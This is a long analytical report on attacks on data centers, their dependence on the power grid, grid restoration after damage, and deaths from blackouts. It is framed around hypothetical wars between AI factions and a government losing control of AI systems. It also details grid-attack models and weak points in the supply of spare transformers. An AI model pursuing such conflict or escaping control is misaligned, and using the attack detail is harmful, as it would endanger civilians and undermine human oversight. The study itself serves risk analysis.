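Iran and Russia both said that the data centers served enemy forces. Iran's claim was plausible in general. According to Kahn, the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including its use of Anthropic's AI model Claude for certain intelligence functions. But RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the particular buildings it hit in March. An Iranian news agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to find out what role these centers played. There is no public evidence that the strikes interrupted any military AI system.

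Economic pressure explains the choice of an American cloud company at least as well. The Gulf states had spent heavily to attract technology firms, and RUSI argues that the strikes damaged the region's reputation as a safe place to invest. Early in the war, an Iranian news agency listed 29 offices, data centers and research centers belonging to seven American companies. An attacker interested only in computing power would have had little reason to include offices. Tetiana Trach, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, similarly links Russia's campaign to its wider effort to damage Ukraine's economy and make civilian life harder.

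Retaliation also played a large part. *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed* (Williams, 2026) reports that Iran presented its July strike as a response to American attacks on civilian infrastructure, although Goldman reports a statement that again cited Amazon's military work. A senior official told mitk.am that Ukraine wanted to show Russia that both sides could attack data centers. A Russian pro-war blogger wrote that the two countries had previously treated data centers as informally off limits. If so, fear of retaliation deterred such attacks for several years, until Russia broke the restraint even though its own data centers were more exposed. Bendett thinks Russia did not expect Ukraine's response to go so far so fast. Two AI factions might misjudge each other's response in the same way.

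These attackers targeted both computers and energy, so they did not have to choose between them. Iran aimed at refineries and oil exports as well as Amazon's data centers. Russia's November operation hit electrical substations and an oil refinery along with the MKM Telecom server rooms, according to Kommersant's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине*. The cases therefore do not show that an AI faction would prefer server buildings to power stations. They do show how slow repairs can be, which matters when comparing the two targets. Parts of Amazon's capacity were still off after more than six months. Repairs that slow make a strike on the building more attractive, especially when the rival has trouble importing new chips.

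Data centers are also attractive targets because, as Thanh Niên notes, a drone worth tens of thousands of dollars can badly damage one worth billions, and the small number of deaths limits criticism of the attacker. The historian Phillips O'Brien expects governments to treat data centers as legitimate strategic targets from now on, even in conflicts short of war. An attempted arson at a data center in Vilnius on October 18 may be an early example. Some reports claimed Russia had commissioned it, but CEOBS thinks the attackers were more likely targeting Starlink satellite equipment.

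Attackers cannot easily tell whose work a data center is doing. RUSI points out that cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where they keep each customer's data, and that work can move between buildings and countries. This was a minor problem for Iran, which could hurt the United States by damaging any large American company, but it would be a serious one for an AI faction that wanted to stop a particular rival. If the rival's copies were running on rented machines in unknown places, the faction might try hacking them instead of attacking physically. It might also attack every building that could be hosting them, or the power supply those buildings share, either of which would cut off many people unconnected to the rival.

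## Operating records: how far data centers can be separated from the public grid

If data centers' electricity supply were attacked, the number of bystanders who lost power would depend on how separate the data centers were from the public grid. Data centers already disconnect from the grid for a few hours at a time, and a handful run without it, so their operating records offer some evidence about the effects of separation.

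### Four degrees of separation

Most data centers take all their power from the public grid and keep diesel generators for emergencies. When the grid fails, batteries supply power until the generators start. In Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, regulators had permitted more than 10,500 of these generators, totaling 27 gigawatts of capacity, by the end of 2025, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*.

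Data centers' backup generators rarely run for long. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators* cites a state report which found that most operators had no more than two minor outages per site in two years, and that nearly all lasted between one and five hours. There is therefore little experience of how a whole cluster of data centers would cope with a week on diesel.

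A second group of sites generates some power on-site and takes the rest from the grid. A third group generates all its own power and keeps the grid as backup. The last group has no grid connection. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia this way since September 2025, using eight gas turbines, because the local utility could not connect it for years. The company still plans to connect to the grid eventually, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

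| Arrangement | If the public grid fails | If the on-site plant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with diesel backup | The site runs until its fuel runs out | No effect while the grid works |
| Grid plus on-site generation | The site may run at reduced capacity | The site needs more power from the grid |
| On-site generation with grid backup | The site keeps running | The whole load may move to the grid |
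| Full isolation | The site keeps running | The site shuts down and the grid is unaffected |

### Plans and operating plants

Developers have announced far more on-site generation than they have built. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas counted 59 American data centers that by mid-2026 had planned about 90 gigawatts of it, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Only about 2 gigawatts were operating, and another 1 gigawatt or so was under construction. Developers had permits for 36 percent of the total, and another 60 percent was only announced or in early planning.

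Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) describes a separate worldwide count from March. It also found 2 gigawatts of on-site gas generation operating, with 114 gigawatts planned. It found about 7.5 gigawatts under construction, far more than Thomas did, so the two counts probably define construction differently. Neither count separates sites that will stay off the grid from those that will connect later. Nobody seems to have published a total for each of the four arrangements.

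xAI owns or leases about three quarters of the operating capacity in Thomas's count. Its two sites near Memphis have gas turbines totaling 1,498 megawatts. Cleanview, the research company that Thomas runs, expects total American capacity to reach between 5 and 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, depending on delays. Some projects may never be built. Fermi America's website describes its huge Texas project as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months, and the company had no tenant to help it raise money.

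These quantities are small compared with the electricity that data centers already use. The IEA's figure of 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 equals a constant demand of about 55 gigawatts. On-site gas plants with a capacity of 2 gigawatts could supply less than 4 percent of that, even if they ran continuously. For now, cutting off the electricity supply of most data centers would require attacking the public grid.

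### What an isolated site still shares

Consider a data center that draws 1 gigawatt around the clock, including its cooling. It uses 24 gigawatt-hours, or 24 million kilowatt-hours, of electricity a day. The fuel it needs is

fuel per day = electricity per day ÷ (efficiency of the generators × heat in one unit of fuel)

A cubic foot of natural gas holds about 0.304 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a gallon of diesel holds about 40.3. Gas generators that turn 40 percent of the heat into electricity would burn about 200 million cubic feet a day. Diesel generators that are 35 percent efficient would burn about 1.7 million gallons a day.

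The gas figure could be as low as 0.13 billion cubic feet with the most efficient power plants, or as high as 0.24 billion with small turbines that convert a third of the heat into electricity. Many sites will be closer to the higher figure. Thomas found that the most efficient turbines are largely unavailable, so developers are buying truck-mounted generators, turbines designed for aircraft, and engines from a company that usually supplies cruise ships.

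**Gas.** The United States uses roughly 90 billion cubic feet of gas a day, so one such site would add about 0.2 percent. If developers built all 90 gigawatts in Thomas's count and ran them constantly, they would burn about 18 billion cubic feet a day, a fifth of present national use. The local effect could be larger. Virginia DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, says limited regional gas supply has discouraged data centers in Northern Virginia from using gas. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have fueled a 2.45-gigawatt plant for OpenAI and Oracle. By the calculation above, that plant would need about half a billion cubic feet a day.

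Damage to a shared pipeline would affect homes, public power stations and the isolated data center. Gas supply also depends on electricity. During the 2021 storm in Texas, power cuts to gas equipment left power stations short of fuel. A long blackout could therefore eventually stop a gas-fired data center that takes nothing from the grid.

Latitude Media says that diesel generators can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored at the site. Bisnow's *Why Using Diesel Generators At Virginia Data Centers Poses 'A Real Risk'* cites experts who say that tanks typically need refilling every 48 hours. The 1-gigawatt site would need 3.4 million gallons to run for 48 hours and 6.8 million to run for 96. After that, it would need about 200 tanker trucks a day if each carried 8,500 gallons, or one every seven minutes. Hospitals and waterworks also need diesel for their generators in a blackout, and might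 have to compete for the same trucks and drivers. The Bisnow article reports doubts about whether fuel storage in Northern Virginia could meet the demand of so many data centers in one place.

**Water.** A data center that cools by evaporation may keep drawing from the town's mains after the town loses power. If the waterworks has no generator, both the data center and the town will run short of water. A 2025 Texas law, *S.B. No. 6*, makes this easier to avoid by letting water supply corporations generate electricity for their wells, pumps and treatment plants. A waterworks that can run without the grid protects people directly, though most discussion of separation concerns data centers.

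A data center with its own power plant still depends on outside parts and workers. The plant needs repairs, and its owner buys from the same manufacturers as everyone else. Caterpillar supplies a third of the equipment in the projects Thomas tracks, and it also makes generators for hospitals and other public buildings. A site that later connects to the grid will also need transformers, which are already scarce. The technicians who maintain an isolated plant live in nearby towns, and if their homes have no heat or water, the data center may soon have trouble finding staff.

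### When data centers leave the grid together

Data centers that disconnect from the grid can also disrupt power for customers who stay connected. On July 10, 2024, a piece of protective equipment failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line's controls tried several times to restore service, as designed, which caused six voltage drops within 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second. During these drops, data centers with a combined demand of about 1,500 megawatts stopped drawing power from the grid, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

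NERC found that the data centers' own controls had moved this load to backup power and that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it. Some backup systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many of these sites had controls that count voltage drops and, after several in quick succession, keep the building on backup until a person reconnects it. About 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at the third drop and stayed off for hours.

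The grid's frequency rose slightly, from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports voltage. NERC judged that neither rise reached a dangerous level. It was more concerned about the future, because engineers had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station but not for the sudden loss of so much demand. It also warned that reconnecting all the data centers at once could cause another disturbance.

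A similar loss occurred in February 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. In the 2026 loss, a mechanical failure put a Virginia power line out of service, and data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The resulting rise in voltage led others, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to do the same, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and about a dozen other states. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4 percent. Operators brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, and there was no significant effect on reliability.

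The second wave is the most worrying part of this event because some data centers disconnected in response to a problem that other data centers had caused. Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies have copied the same designs from site to site, so thousands of protective devices react in much the same way. Each device protects its own building, but nobody has coordinated them. Savalia thinks data center companies should change the devices' settings before regulators do it for them.

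Both Virginia events began when a single line failed on a grid that was otherwise working normally. In a war, data centers could disconnect in the same way after damage to several lines and power stations, when operators would have fewer ways to correct the imbalance. This would not necessarily cause a blackout, and losing demand can even help a grid that has just lost generation, if the two losses are roughly equal and close together. The danger is that neither the attacker nor the grid's operators could predict how much load would disconnect or when it would return.

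Backup generators protect data centers well during a short outage but poorly against an attacker who keeps the grid down, because they burn so much fuel. If the 3,800 megawatts had stayed on diesel for a full day, the generators would have burned about 6.5 million gallons. Replacing that fuel would take about 760 truckloads, or about one every two minutes.

### Rules for large loads

American regulators have started to treat data centers as both customers of the grid and part of its safety equipment. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity transmission between states, told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write mandatory reliability standards for computing loads. The *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) sets a deadline of December 31, 2026,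 because FERC did not want to depend on voluntary timetables. Savalia reports that NERC's draft rules would cover many sites that draw as little as 20 megawatts.

The first standards will not fix the problem that appeared in Virginia. A PJM manager said they would not include ride-through requirements, which make a data center stay connected through brief changes in voltage or frequency. He expected those requirements in 2027.

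Texas has moved faster. On July 9, 2026, its utility commission voted unanimously for ride-through rules meant to prevent cascading outages (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). The rules took effect on August 1. They should make the grid more stable in ordinary faults, but they also require data centers to tolerate slightly more electrical disturbance before their protection systems act.

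Other rules determine who loses power in a shortage. The 2025 Texas law applies to new or expanded sites of at least 75 megawatts, unless the commission chooses a lower threshold. If such a site has enough backup generation to meet half of its demand, the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), can have the local utility require the site to start its generators or use less power. ERCOT must first use nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market. For most large loads connected after 2025, utilities must also install any equipment needed to disconnect those loads when other customers are being cut off.

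The federal government used similar powers during a winter storm in January 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid Amid Winter Storm* (2026), ERCOT could call on backup generators at data centers and other large facilities. PJM received the same authority. Bisnow's *US Lets Grids Tap Data Centers for Power* says the grid operators could direct data centers to run entirely on their own generators, without the usual limits on emissions and noise. The Department of Energy estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. Such orders leave more grid power for homes but expose people near the data centers to generator exhaust.

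PJM wanted to go further by making large new users either arrange extra power or risk losing their supply before other customers. FERC rejected that part of the plan because states decide which customers to cut off, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC commissioner David Rosner said that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, and asked states to write clear rules. Until they do, PJM cannot cut power to data centers before homes and hospitals.

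Federal regulators are also changing how large users connect to the grid. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules, including the rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant or can reduce their power use on request. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains that all six have proposed new rules, which differ on cost, on cuts in an emergency and on whether a project must bring its own power supply. Data centers may therefore end up easier to separate from the grid in some regions than in others.

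Texas has received more connection requests than its process can handle. By August 2026, projects in ERCOT's queue had requested more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit, and ERCOT stopped approving new connections for data centers of 75 megawatts or more. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by late November that this pause had ended. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Public Utility Commission had meanwhile adopted connection standards softer than its first proposal, with longer deadlines and no non-refundable fee. Long waits encourage developers to build their own power plants, so restrictions that protect the grid may also lead to more data centers that do not need it.

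A large data center that draws directly from an existing power station could make its own supply more secure by leaving less power for the public. In Texas, ERCOT must study the effect of such a proposal, and the commission can impose conditions. The conditions must require that, when ERCOT expects an emergency, the station offer the grid at least as much controllable capacity as it did before the arrangement.

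### Cutting off a rival without blacking out a city

An attacker could shut down a fully isolated data center by disabling its power plant, without cutting power to the nearest town. An attacker that cared about civilians, or still needed the public grid, would therefore have a reason to choose that plant over a substation that serves both a data center and a town. The town benefits only if the attacker hits the site's own plant and leaves the shared pipeline alone.

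A data center that uses the grid as backup offers less protection. When its own plant fails, it may suddenly draw a gigawatt from the grid, which affects other users much like the loss of a large power station. Grid operators keep reserves for such losses, but in a war they might already have used them. They could avoid the problem by refusing to take the extra load automatically, in which case the site would behave like an isolated one.

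A government that had lost control of the AI systems in a data center might be able to shut the site down without force. The equipment that Texas requires for emergencies could also let a utility disconnect a single data center at the government's request. Diesel would then keep the machines running for two to four days, or longer if trucks kept arriving. A gas company could similarly close the supply to a single site. A fully isolated site has no grid connection to switch off, so a government would have to stop its fuel or enter the site. Cutting off power or fuel works only if people still control the switches, valves and trucks.

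Separating data centers from the public grid could make fighting more likely. In Fearon's bargaining model, a war that does less damage to both sides leaves them fewer settlements that both prefer to fighting. An attacker that can stop a rival's machines without losing its own electricity, or provoking the people of a whole city, has less reason to hold back. Separation might therefore reduce the deaths from each attack but increase the number of attacks. The operating records don't show which effect would be larger.

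### A faction that no longer needs the grid

A faction with its own power plants would lose little if the public grid failed, so it would have less reason to avoid attacking the grid than a faction that depended on it. Few could be in that position today, because only about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation is operating and most AI computing would stop if a grid outage outlasted the diesel supply. But this capacity is concentrated, so a faction that ran mainly on xAI's machines near Memphis would have far more generation of its own than one spread across ordinary data centers.

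Even a few days of diesel backup could make a faction more willing to attack the public grid. If it expected to win before its fuel ran out, it might accept a blackout even though it could not survive one lasting a month. Its rival would probably have diesel too, so the faction would gain little from the attack in that time unless the rival had less fuel or the rival's generators failed.

A faction whose data centers are off the electricity grid still depends on gas, water, parts and human labor, so it has some stake in the public supply. That stake is weaker than if the faction shared a power line with the public, and an outage would take longer to affect the faction. A city could be without power for days before the outage stopped a compressor or kept a technician from coming to work.

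## Engineering studies: how long a damaged grid stays down

The length of a blackout determines how much an attacker gains and how much bystanders suffer. In the invented example of strikes on a rival's compute, an attack on the power supply was worth more than one on the server hall only if it kept the machines off for more than 75 days. Few blackouts last that long. How long it takes to restore power depends mainly on whether the equipment still works and whether any part of the grid is still running.

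| State of the grid | What operators must do | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment switched off but intact | Check it and reconnect it | Hours to days |
| Total shutdown | Restart power stations and rebuild the grid in sections | Hours to days, possibly weeks |
| Equipment destroyed | Repair or replace it | Months to years without spares |

### Restarting an intact grid

Protective devices switch off grid equipment when voltage or current could damage it. If nearby parts of the grid still have power, operators can use them to restore power to the rest. In 2003 a blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario affected 55 million people. Most places had power again within seven hours, though some waited up to four days.

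A total shutdown is harder to reverse because most power stations need electricity to start. A coal plant, for example, needs it to run conveyors and fans. Operators must carry out a black start, which begins with plants that need no outside supply. The *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, published by Great Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, describes the steps. A self-starting plant energizes the lines around it and forms a "power island". Operators connect customers to the island in blocks, keeping supply and demand in balance, and add more power stations as it grows. They then join the islands together.

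Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on April 28, 2025, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Spain had eight power islands running by 15:30 (Power Peak Digest). Although some of the first black-start attempts failed, Portugal's transmission network was back by 00:22 the next day and Spain's by 04:00. Spain's grid operator had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 07:00 (Red Eléctrica 2025). Most data centers have enough diesel to outlast a blackout of this length, so a faction that caused one might cut off power to millions of homes without stopping its rival.

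Britain plans for a slower recovery. By the end of 2026, NESO must be able to restore 60 percent of demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days. Owners of 83 percent of contracted generating capacity have confirmed that their plants will be able to cope with a blackout for 72 hours, so a plant that had to wait until the fourth or fifth day might be unable to restart without help. NESO also warns that telephones may work for only a short time after a national blackout, which would make it harder to coordinate the recovery. Such problems, or further attacks during the restart, could stretch a black start to weeks.

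### Why large transformers take so long to replace

Large power transformers usually determine how long it takes to replace destroyed equipment. Manufacturers design each one for a particular project and test it individually, according to CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for the industry. Power Magazine reports that in a 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, waits averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect power stations to the grid. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the typical transformer wait in 2021 at around 50 weeks. By May 2026, pv magazine (2026) was reporting waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

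Data centers are part of the reason transformers are scarce. Between 2019 and 2025, American demand grew 274 percent for step-up transformers and 116 percent for substation transformers. Power Magazine attributes this growth to grid modernization and the construction of power plants and data centers. Wood Mackenzie estimated that power transformer supply would fall 30 percent short of demand in 2025. Data center operators now compete with power companies for the same factory slots.

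Much of the wait for new grid equipment is probably time in the manufacturer's queue. Oleksandr Kharchenko, a Ukrainian energy analyst, told Radio NV that equipment for Ukraine's grid takes about six to eight months to make once production starts, according to Telegraf (2026). In an emergency, a government could shorten the wait by taking a transformer that a factory was building for someone else, but a transformer designed for one substation may not suit another.

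Utilities can also share spare transformers, as many American utilities do through the Spare Transformer Equipment Program. If terrorists destroy a member's substation and the president declares an emergency, the other members must sell their spares to that member. This lets each company prepare for a large loss without buying every spare itself, but it only works if the attacker hits a few members at a time.

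### What grid-attack models calculate

Engineers use optimization models to estimate the worst damage that an attacker with limited resources could do, so that they know what to protect. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, treat the problem as a contest with two moves. The attacker chooses which components to destroy, and the operator then limits the damage by changing the output of the surviving power stations and deciding which customers to cut off. The model looks for

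the attack that maximizes (the lowest cost the operator can achieve afterwards)

where the cost includes generating electricity and a large penalty for each unit of demand that goes unmet.

Salmeron and colleagues tested the model on an imaginary grid with 2,850 megawatts of demand. One attack cut off 1,373 megawatts at first and another only 1,258, but the second did more damage overall because repairs took longer. When the model included repair times, the worst attack they found left 557,712 megawatt-hours of demand unmet, about eight days of the grid's entire consumption. Protecting two sites reduced the worst loss to about four days' consumption. The test grid is small, so a national grid might not be as cheap to protect.

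Several assumptions make the attacker stronger than most real attackers. It knows the whole grid, strikes everything almost at once and never fails. Ukrinform's *Ukrenergo saves half of its substation equipment through passive protection* reports that protective structures have saved half of the substation equipment belonging to Ukraine's national grid operator. Other assumptions help the operator, who always finds the best response, keeps full control of the grid and faces no spreading blackout. An AI faction might know more about a grid than a human attacker and might also disrupt the grid's control systems, so the assumptions about the attacker could become more realistic and those about the operator less so.

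The repair times are the weakest part of the calculation. Salmeron and colleagues assume that replacing a transformer takes 768 hours, or 32 days. That is plausible if a spare is available, but the average wait for a new one in 2025 was 28 times as long. They left the effects of different spares policies to future work. *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2009) extended the method to larger grids and to customers' economic losses at each stage of repair. But the user still has to supply the repair times, so the model's estimate of a long outage can be no more accurate than the user's guess about spares.

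The attacker in these models also tries to maximize total damage across all customers. An AI faction would want to shut down a rival's data centers, and might choose a smaller attack. The harm to everyone else would then depend partly on whom the operator cut off first. The 2004 model allows a different penalty for cutting off each type of customer, though the tests used only one. If an operator set a higher penalty for cutting off data centers than homes, the homes would lose power first.

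### How far a blackout spreads

Salmeron and colleagues calculate what remains out of service after the first disturbance has settled. Cascading-failure models instead simulate the disturbance itself. When a power line fails, its electricity shifts to other lines. The simulation removes any line that is now overloaded, recalculates the flows, and repeats until no more lines fail.

*A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) used this method on a model of a large American grid. Every simulated cascade that led to a large blackout began with a period in which few lines failed and the damage stayed local. This suggests that operators could stop most large blackouts if they acted in time. But real operators can't always do so. In 2003, a failed alarm system left control room staff unaware of the trouble. In Spain, problems grew into a complete blackout within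 about 90 seconds, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

The Spanish blackout also showed that the simplest models, which track only overloaded lines, cannot reproduce failures caused by changes in voltage. In Spain, rising voltage made one generator after another disconnect, which had never before contributed to a blackout on the continental European grid. The same models cannot reproduce the events in Virginia, where data centers left the grid because of changes in voltage. More detailed models can include voltage, but they need much more computing power, as well as data that grid companies often keep confidential.

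Few simulators can be checked against a particular blackout because complete records are rare, according to *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022). Researchers often check instead whether a model reproduces the overall pattern of blackouts. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) notes that North American blackouts follow a power law, so very large ones are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. A model that reproduces this pattern may be right about the general risk of large blackouts and still be wrong about the effect of a specific attack. Historical records also mostly cover accidents and bad weather, which seldom destroy equipment in many places at once.

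### What repairs in Ukraine show

Ukraine restored much of its grid faster than the waiting times for new transformers would suggest. Russia's first winter of attacks damaged 40 to 50 percent of the transmission grid. Ukrenergo made its substations almost fully functional in eight to nine months and repaired or rebuilt 5,000 kilometers of power lines, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Ukrenergo restores operation of 95% of electrical substations* (2023). It installed about one large transformer a month before the invasion and six or seven times as many during the heaviest attacks, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Ukraine’s power grid has already been rebuilt by 50-60% of the plan* (2023). Most of the wartime transformers must have come from existing stocks, repairs or donors, because new orders would have arrived too late.

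Donors sent Ukraine much more than transformers. According to To Vima (2026), by January 2026 the European Union had delivered nearly 10,000 generators and moved an entire thermal power station to Ukraine from Lithuania. Ukraine also imported record amounts of electricity that winter. Its energy minister told state companies to buy at least half their power abroad, as Sigmalive's *To Kίεβο αυξάνει τις εισαγωγές σε ενέργεια εξαιτίας του πολέμου* reports.

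Operators rationed the remaining power, supplying critical services first, then homes and finally businesses, according to ČT24's *Ukrajinské elektrárny zamrzají, technici vybavení nahřívají párou i plameny*. Most households therefore had electricity for part of the day, even when supply fell short of demand. The operator in the 2004 model can also ration power, but it has no neighbors to import from and no donors. A forecast that combined this model with factory waiting times would have been too pessimistic about Ukraine's first recovery. The original assumption of 32 days per transformer was probably more accurate while Ukraine still had spares.

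Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, then head of Ukrenergo, said in 2024 that damaged thermal and hydroelectric plants would take weeks, months or even years to repair, according to Nordot. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine has repaired over half of power generation capacities* (2025) reports that Ukraine had rebuilt more than half of its damaged generating capacity by July 2025. Russia then resumed heavy attacks, and Ukraine lost another 8.5 gigawatts between October and January. ČT24's *Závod s časem. Ukrajina před topnou sezonou opravuje energetickou infrastrukturu* describes a large substation that was still out of service in September 2026 after an attack the previous winter, leaving people who depended on it with power cuts even in summer.

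Repeated attacks use up the spares that make quick repairs possible. If an attacker destroys equipment faster than new equipment arrives, then

months until spares run out = spares in stock ÷ (units destroyed per month − units delivered per month)

In a hypothetical example, an operator has 30 spare transformers, loses 8 a month and receives 3. It can replace every loss for six months. After that, the number of missing transformers grows by five a month, and the blackouts start to get worse even though the attacks have not intensified.

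Ukraine may be approaching this point. In November 2026 Kharchenko expected Ukraine's stocks of repair equipment to run short by February or March if the attacks continued. New supplies were slow to arrive, partly because some contracts were still unsigned seven or eight months after donors had provided the money. Ivan Yuryk, a member of Ukrenergo's board, said the company's main bottlenecks were high-voltage equipment and a shortage of reliable contractors (Fakty ICTV, 2026).

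Crews also need enough time between attacks to make repairs. Vivdych's *Fix it, get hit again* (2026) reports that air-raid alerts can stop repairs for hours and that Ukraine's energy minister has accused Russia of targeting repair crews. Kharchenko thought that about a week of undisturbed work could reduce power cuts in Kyiv to four hours at most. UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* says that DTEK, a private power company, restored electricity to nearly 8 million households in November, its highest monthly total of the war. The total probably counts many households more than once, because crews had repaired some facilities dozens of times. By December 4, most regions had scheduled power cuts around the clock.

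### If no neighbor can help

The countries that helped Ukraine had working grids and factories. If AI factions attacked grids worldwide, no country would have much electricity to export, and each would want to keep its own spare transformers. In the invented example, the operator's stock would last less than four months without deliveries.

Countries could still attempt a black start, because it begins with plants that need no outside supply, but it would be riskier without help from neighboring grids. Spain and Portugal restarted their grids with hydroelectric plants and support from France and Morocco, according to FAU (2025), a report from a German university. The rest of Europe had suffered no significant disturbance, so operators in Spain had a stable grid to reconnect to. Without one, they would have depended entirely on their own power islands, and each failed attempt would have delayed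 the recovery further.

Replacing destroyed transformers would be the bigger problem. Factories need electricity to make and test them, and so do their suppliers of metal and other materials. The shortage of power would not necessarily prevent recovery, because a transformer factory uses far less power than the cities its products serve. A government with a little electricity could supply the factory first. It might find it harder to get imported parts and skilled workers to a factory in a region without reliable food, water or transport.

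A country could get transformers sooner by taking another customer's place in the queue, but that would not solve a worldwide shortage, because the world can install only what it has in stock or can make. If a war destroyed as many large transformers as factories normally produce in three years, replacing them would take about three years at normal output, even if nobody ordered any for new data centers. It would take longer if the transformer factories were damaged. Operators could shorten the wait by moving transformers from closed factories, disused power stations or wrecked data centers, if the designs were compatible.

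Operators could restore some electricity before replacing everything that was destroyed. As in Ukraine, they could reconnect the equipment that still worked and ration the power, supplying hospitals and waterworks first. After a worldwide attack that destroyed many transformers, most places might have only a few hours of power a day for years, if the fighting stopped and enough power stations still had fuel. If the factions kept attacking, crews might be unable to maintain even that.

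## Public health studies: how deaths rise as a power cut lengthens

How many people a blackout kills depends largely on which reserves run out before the power returns. An electric ventilator without a battery stops at once. A hospital's diesel may last days, a patient's insulin weeks, and the world's food stocks several months. A blackout that lasts ten times as long can kill far more than ten times as many people, because each reserve that runs out adds a new cause of death.

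Researchers have studied peacetime power cuts that lasted from a few hours to many months. Their work is the best evidence on the claim that people die when they lose shared infrastructure, which is the last step of the argument about a war over compute. But storms or technical faults caused these power cuts, and people elsewhere still had electricity and could send help, so a war that blacked out many countries at once would probably be deadlier.

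### Which dangers come first

| Time without power | What fails | How people die |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Home medical equipment, elevators, traffic lights, telephones | Loss of breathing support, carbon monoxide poisoning, fires, accidents, late ambulances |
| Days | Heating, air conditioning, water pressure, backup generators | Hypothermia, heatstroke, heart and lung disease |
| Weeks | Dialysis, drug supplies, sewage treatment | Kidney failure, complications of diabetes, infections |
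| Months | Production and transport of food | Hunger, and diseases that hunger makes worse |

Some of the earliest deaths are from carbon monoxide poisoning, when people run generators or stoves indoors to replace the lost electricity. Patients who use ventilators or oxygen equipment at home also need help quickly, and many call an ambulance or go to a hospital, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. As in Ukraine, residents of tall buildings in New York lost their elevators and water pumps during the 2003 blackout, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*.

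Over the next few days, the weather matters more. A house without heating or air conditioning slowly approaches the outdoor temperature, which is hardest on old or sick people. Waterworks may run out of generator fuel at about the same time.

The boundary between days and weeks is approximate. Kidney patients usually need dialysis three times a week, so some are in danger within days if their clinic has no generator. Insulin keeps for about a month without refrigeration, so after that diabetics depend on new deliveries. Infections spread as people drink contaminated water, and such infections contributed to the deaths of Iraqi children in 1991.

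Researchers count deaths from a power cut in two ways. One is to use official lists of deaths that a doctor or police officer linked to the power cut, but these miss, for example, a heart patient whose ambulance came too late. The other is to estimate excess deaths by comparing all deaths with the number expected. This estimate includes such patients, but also anyone who died of something else that happened at the same time, such as a storm or an epidemic.

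### A day without power: New York and Spain

The August 2003 blackout left all of New York City without power for parts of two days. In the main study of its effect on mortality, published in 2012, Anderson and Bell used a regression model to compare those days with similar days without a blackout. Deaths from accidents rose by 122 percent (95 percent confidence interval 28 to 287) and deaths from other causes by 25 percent (12 to 41). Total deaths rose by 28 percent, or about 90 excess deaths.

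People aged 65 to 74 had the largest increase. Anderson and Bell suggested that climbing stairs and walking home had strained people with weak hearts or lungs, and that closed pharmacies, slower ambulances, polluted air and heat may have contributed. Mortality also remained elevated for the rest of the month, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of nursing homes. The blackout is therefore unlikely to have killed only people who would have died within a few days anyway.

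The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was much larger but seems to have had a smaller effect. It lasted about ten hours, and officials attributed eight deaths to it, half of them from carbon monoxide or fires. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's daily monitoring system to look for additional deaths. The system's model predicted 3,483 deaths over the three days from April 28, and registries recorded 3,630. The difference of 147, or 4.2 percent, has a confidence interval from −35 to 330, so it could be due to chance. García-García and colleagues ranked the difference twelfth among those for 162 three-day periods from the same season in six years.

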